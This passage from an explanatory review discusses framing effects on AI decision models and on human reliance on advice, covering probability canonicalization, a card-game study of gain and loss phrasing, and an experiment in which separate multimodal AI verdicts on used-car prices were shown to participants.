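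Wording can also change the probabilities a model gives even when its choices barely change. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. In a version of the disease problem, Jev chose the certain option every time under the gain wording and 97% of the time under the loss wording. But the loss wording raised the probability it gave to the risky option by about 34 percentage points. In an edited version of the problem, the loss wording lowered that probability by about 11 points, so a developer couldn't correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount.

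These probabilities matter when software acts on them. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model gives that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though the model's preferred option is the same.

### Probability canonicalization

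Few people would take the trouble to convert every version of a problem to one standard form, as Kahneman and Tversky suggested, but a computer can do it automatically. Zhang and colleagues call their method *probability canonicalization*. For the startup question in its loss wording, it works as follows:

1. Take the probability in the question and the event it refers to. Here the chance of *not* having a positive outcome is 40%.
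2. Subtract it from 100% to get the chance of the opposite event, which is 60%.
3. Replace the original sentence with one that gives both figures in a fixed order. The new sentence puts the probability of a positive outcome at 60% and the probability of no positive outcome at 40%.
4. Send the rewritten question to the model.

The gain wording starts from 60% instead of 40% but produces the same sentence. In the test with 32 scenarios, canonicalization reduced category changes between the wordings from 34.2% to 6.7% and removed the difference in risk ratings.

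Zhang and colleagues compared this with an instruction telling the model to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative. Even with this instruction, the category changed in 22.8% of pairs.

Canonicalization works by giving both questions the same text, so only chance variation can make the answers differ, and 6.7% is close to the 7.1% that Zhang and colleagues found when they repeated an identical question. The model remains as sensitive to wording as before. In DeKay's complete descriptions of the disease problem, by contrast, the two versions still used different words.

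The standard sentence mentions success first, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether mentioning failure first would change the advice. If the order did matter, canonicalization would give every user the same advice, but that advice would depend on the order the designer chose. Rewriting the question could also remove a user's hint that they were worried.

In the experiment, each question had one probability in a known place. A deployed system would have to find the probability in the user's own text and check that subtracting it from 100% makes sense. If a lawyer says that a case has a 60% chance of victory and a 25% chance of defeat, with a settlement otherwise, subtracting 60% from 100% doesn't give the chance of defeat. The method also hasn't been shown to work beyond the three models in the repeated test, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chandramouli and Gernand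 used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to write paraphrases but did not test it.

### Advice that names the card to avoid

Chang (2025), in *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames*, studied how people respond to the wording of advice, using a simulated adviser in a card game, not a language model. In each of 100 rounds, 38 students chose between a green card and a blue one. The correct card earned a reward and the other brought a loss. Before each choice, the students saw advice that was right 60% of the time. To recommend green, the adviser could say either that choosing green would bring a reward or that choosing blue would bring a loss. With only two cards, these amount to the same advice.

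The students followed positively phrased advice 78% of the time and negatively phrased advice 70% of the time. One explanation is that the negative version names the card to avoid, so the reader has to work out which one to choose.

Following the advice more often hardly helped. Suppose that people follow right and wrong advice equally often, and let f be the share of advice they follow. They choose correctly when they follow right advice or reject wrong advice, so their share of correct choices is

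0.6f + 0.4(1 − f).

This gives 55.6% when f is 78% and 54.0% when f is 70%. The students actually scored 57% and 54%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

In Chang's second experiment, participants could only gain money in one task, by choosing correctly, and could only lose it in the other, by choosing wrongly. The abstract lists 74 participants, but the analysis covers 39. In the gain task, people followed positively phrased advice about 14 percentage points more often than negatively phrased advice. In the loss task, there was almost no difference.

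Chang suggests that advice is more persuasive when its phrasing matches the task. A statistical model of how people learned from the advice supports this, because it gave slightly more weight to negative phrasing in the loss task, but people's choices did not show that preference. Grammar may explain the pattern more simply. In the gain task, the negative advice both named the card to avoid and contained the word "not" ("you will not receive a reward"). In the loss task, the positive advice contained "not" instead ("you will not incur loss"), so each phrasing in that task had one feature that made it harder to follow. Chang acknowledges that negation could have influenced the results.

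### Three verdicts in place of one

A designer can also change advice by showing the parts it came from. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 judged each car once from photographs, once from technical specifications, and once from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate verdicts. Within each half, half the people saw written explanations.

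Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and Mishra and colleagues selected the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time. They measured appropriate reliance as the share of correct decisions.

| What people saw | Correct decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.3% |
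| Combined verdict with explanation | 63.9% | 71.8% | 40.0% |
| All three verdicts with explanations | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

Adding both the separate verdicts and the explanations raised correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. Over the whole experiment, the separate verdicts raised correct decisions by about 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The explanations raised them by about 2.9 points, which was significant in the one-sided test that Mishra and colleagues had planned.

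People decided correctly more often without getting much better at recognising bad advice. Because the AI was right about three cars in four, the shares of correct decisions in the first and last rows are

0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%

0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% = 66.9%

People with all the verdicts and explanations followed right advice 9.6 points more often, which raised their score by 7.2 points. They also followed wrong advice 8.4 points more often, but wrong advice was a third as common, so this lowered their score by only 2.1 points, for a net gain of 5.1. Someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad could have scored 75% by accepting every verdict, well above any of the four groups' scores.

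Comparing how often people follow right and wrong advice is a better test of whether they can tell the two apart. When they saw only the combined verdict, they followed 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice, a gap of 11.6 points. When they saw everything on the screen, the gap was 12.8 points. If their behaviour changed in the same way with an AI that was right only 40% of the time, they would gain 3.8 points from following more right advice and lose 5.0 from following more wrong advice, so the fuller display would make their decisions worse.

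The separate verdicts had their effect only when they agreed. For those cars, showing them raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the photographs and the specifications led to different verdicts, showing the disagreement changed almost nothing. Yet agreement was no guide to accuracy, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate ones agreed.

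Participants had some reason to find agreement convincing. If two independent experts are each right 75% of the time, both are right in 56.25% of cases and both wrong in 6.25%, so when they agree they are right 90% of the time. In the experiment, however, both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Participants received no feedback that could have shown them that agreement was uninformative.

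Splitting advice to give a separate verdict on the photographs adds information, even if it turns out to be useless, whereas splitting a lottery branch into two with the same prize adds none. People who choose differently after reading the separate verdict therefore don't violate description invariance.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they disagree. This would avoid the unwarranted boost from agreement, but their participants did not use disagreement when they saw it. They may have needed to know how often the AI is wrong in such cases, which in this study was one time in four, whether or not the verdicts agreed.
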